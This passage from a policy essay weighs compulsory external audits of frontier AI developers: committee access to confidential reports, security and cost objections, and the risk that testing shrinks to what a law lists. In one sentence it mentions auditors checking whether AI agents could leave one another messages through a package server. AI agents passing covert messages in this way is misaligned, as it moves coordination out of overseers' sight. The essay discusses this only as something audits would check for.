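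Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. This fairly answers Anthropic's objection, since a committee does not build AI models. The report could still leak, but Anthropic could limit that risk by letting a few members read it in a supervised room.

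The committee might not learn much from access alone, because even experts found the evidence hard to interpret. It would need an adviser, perhaps from UK AISI, who could do the work of a second auditor. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have no practical way to enforce a demand for records that an American company keeps in the United States.

### Arguments against compulsion

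Compulsory audits would give more people access to developers' most valuable secrets. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting outsiders to what they need to know, for only as long as they need it. That conflicts with AAL-3, under which auditors can examine anything for years. A team of government evaluators that moved between several companies would be a particularly attractive target for spies. METR's security incidents also show that expert testers can make basic mistakes. But thousands of employees already have some access to these companies' systems, and a few vetted auditors using company equipment on company premises would add fairly little risk. These security concerns are more useful for deciding how auditors should work than whether to require audits.

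Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers, which can afford several million dollars a year. It is stronger for small ones, but a law can exempt them, as SB 53 does by applying its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Skilled auditors are harder to find than the money to pay them. If six companies hire auditors in the same month, some may get inexperienced ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that the field must grow quickly without losing quality. A law that took effect before there were enough auditors could lead to many reassuring but superficial reports.

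The most serious objection is that testing may shrink to what the law lists, because developers would prepare for those tests and auditors would have little reason to look further. The list would also go out of date quickly. A law written in early 2025 might have required the kind of capture-the-flag tasks that the best models now solve almost every time, but it probably would not have required auditors to check whether agents could leave one another messages through a package server. Developers might also become less open. OpenAI voluntarily told METR about incidents inside the company, and its lawyers might advise against such disclosures if each one could lead to a fine.

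A law can reduce this danger by requiring access instead of particular tests and letting auditors choose their methods. Auditors with this freedom may apply different standards to different companies, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to inspect the auditors. The law can also spare companies the heaviest penalties if they promptly report their own incidents, as aviation regulators do for some mistakes that pilots report.
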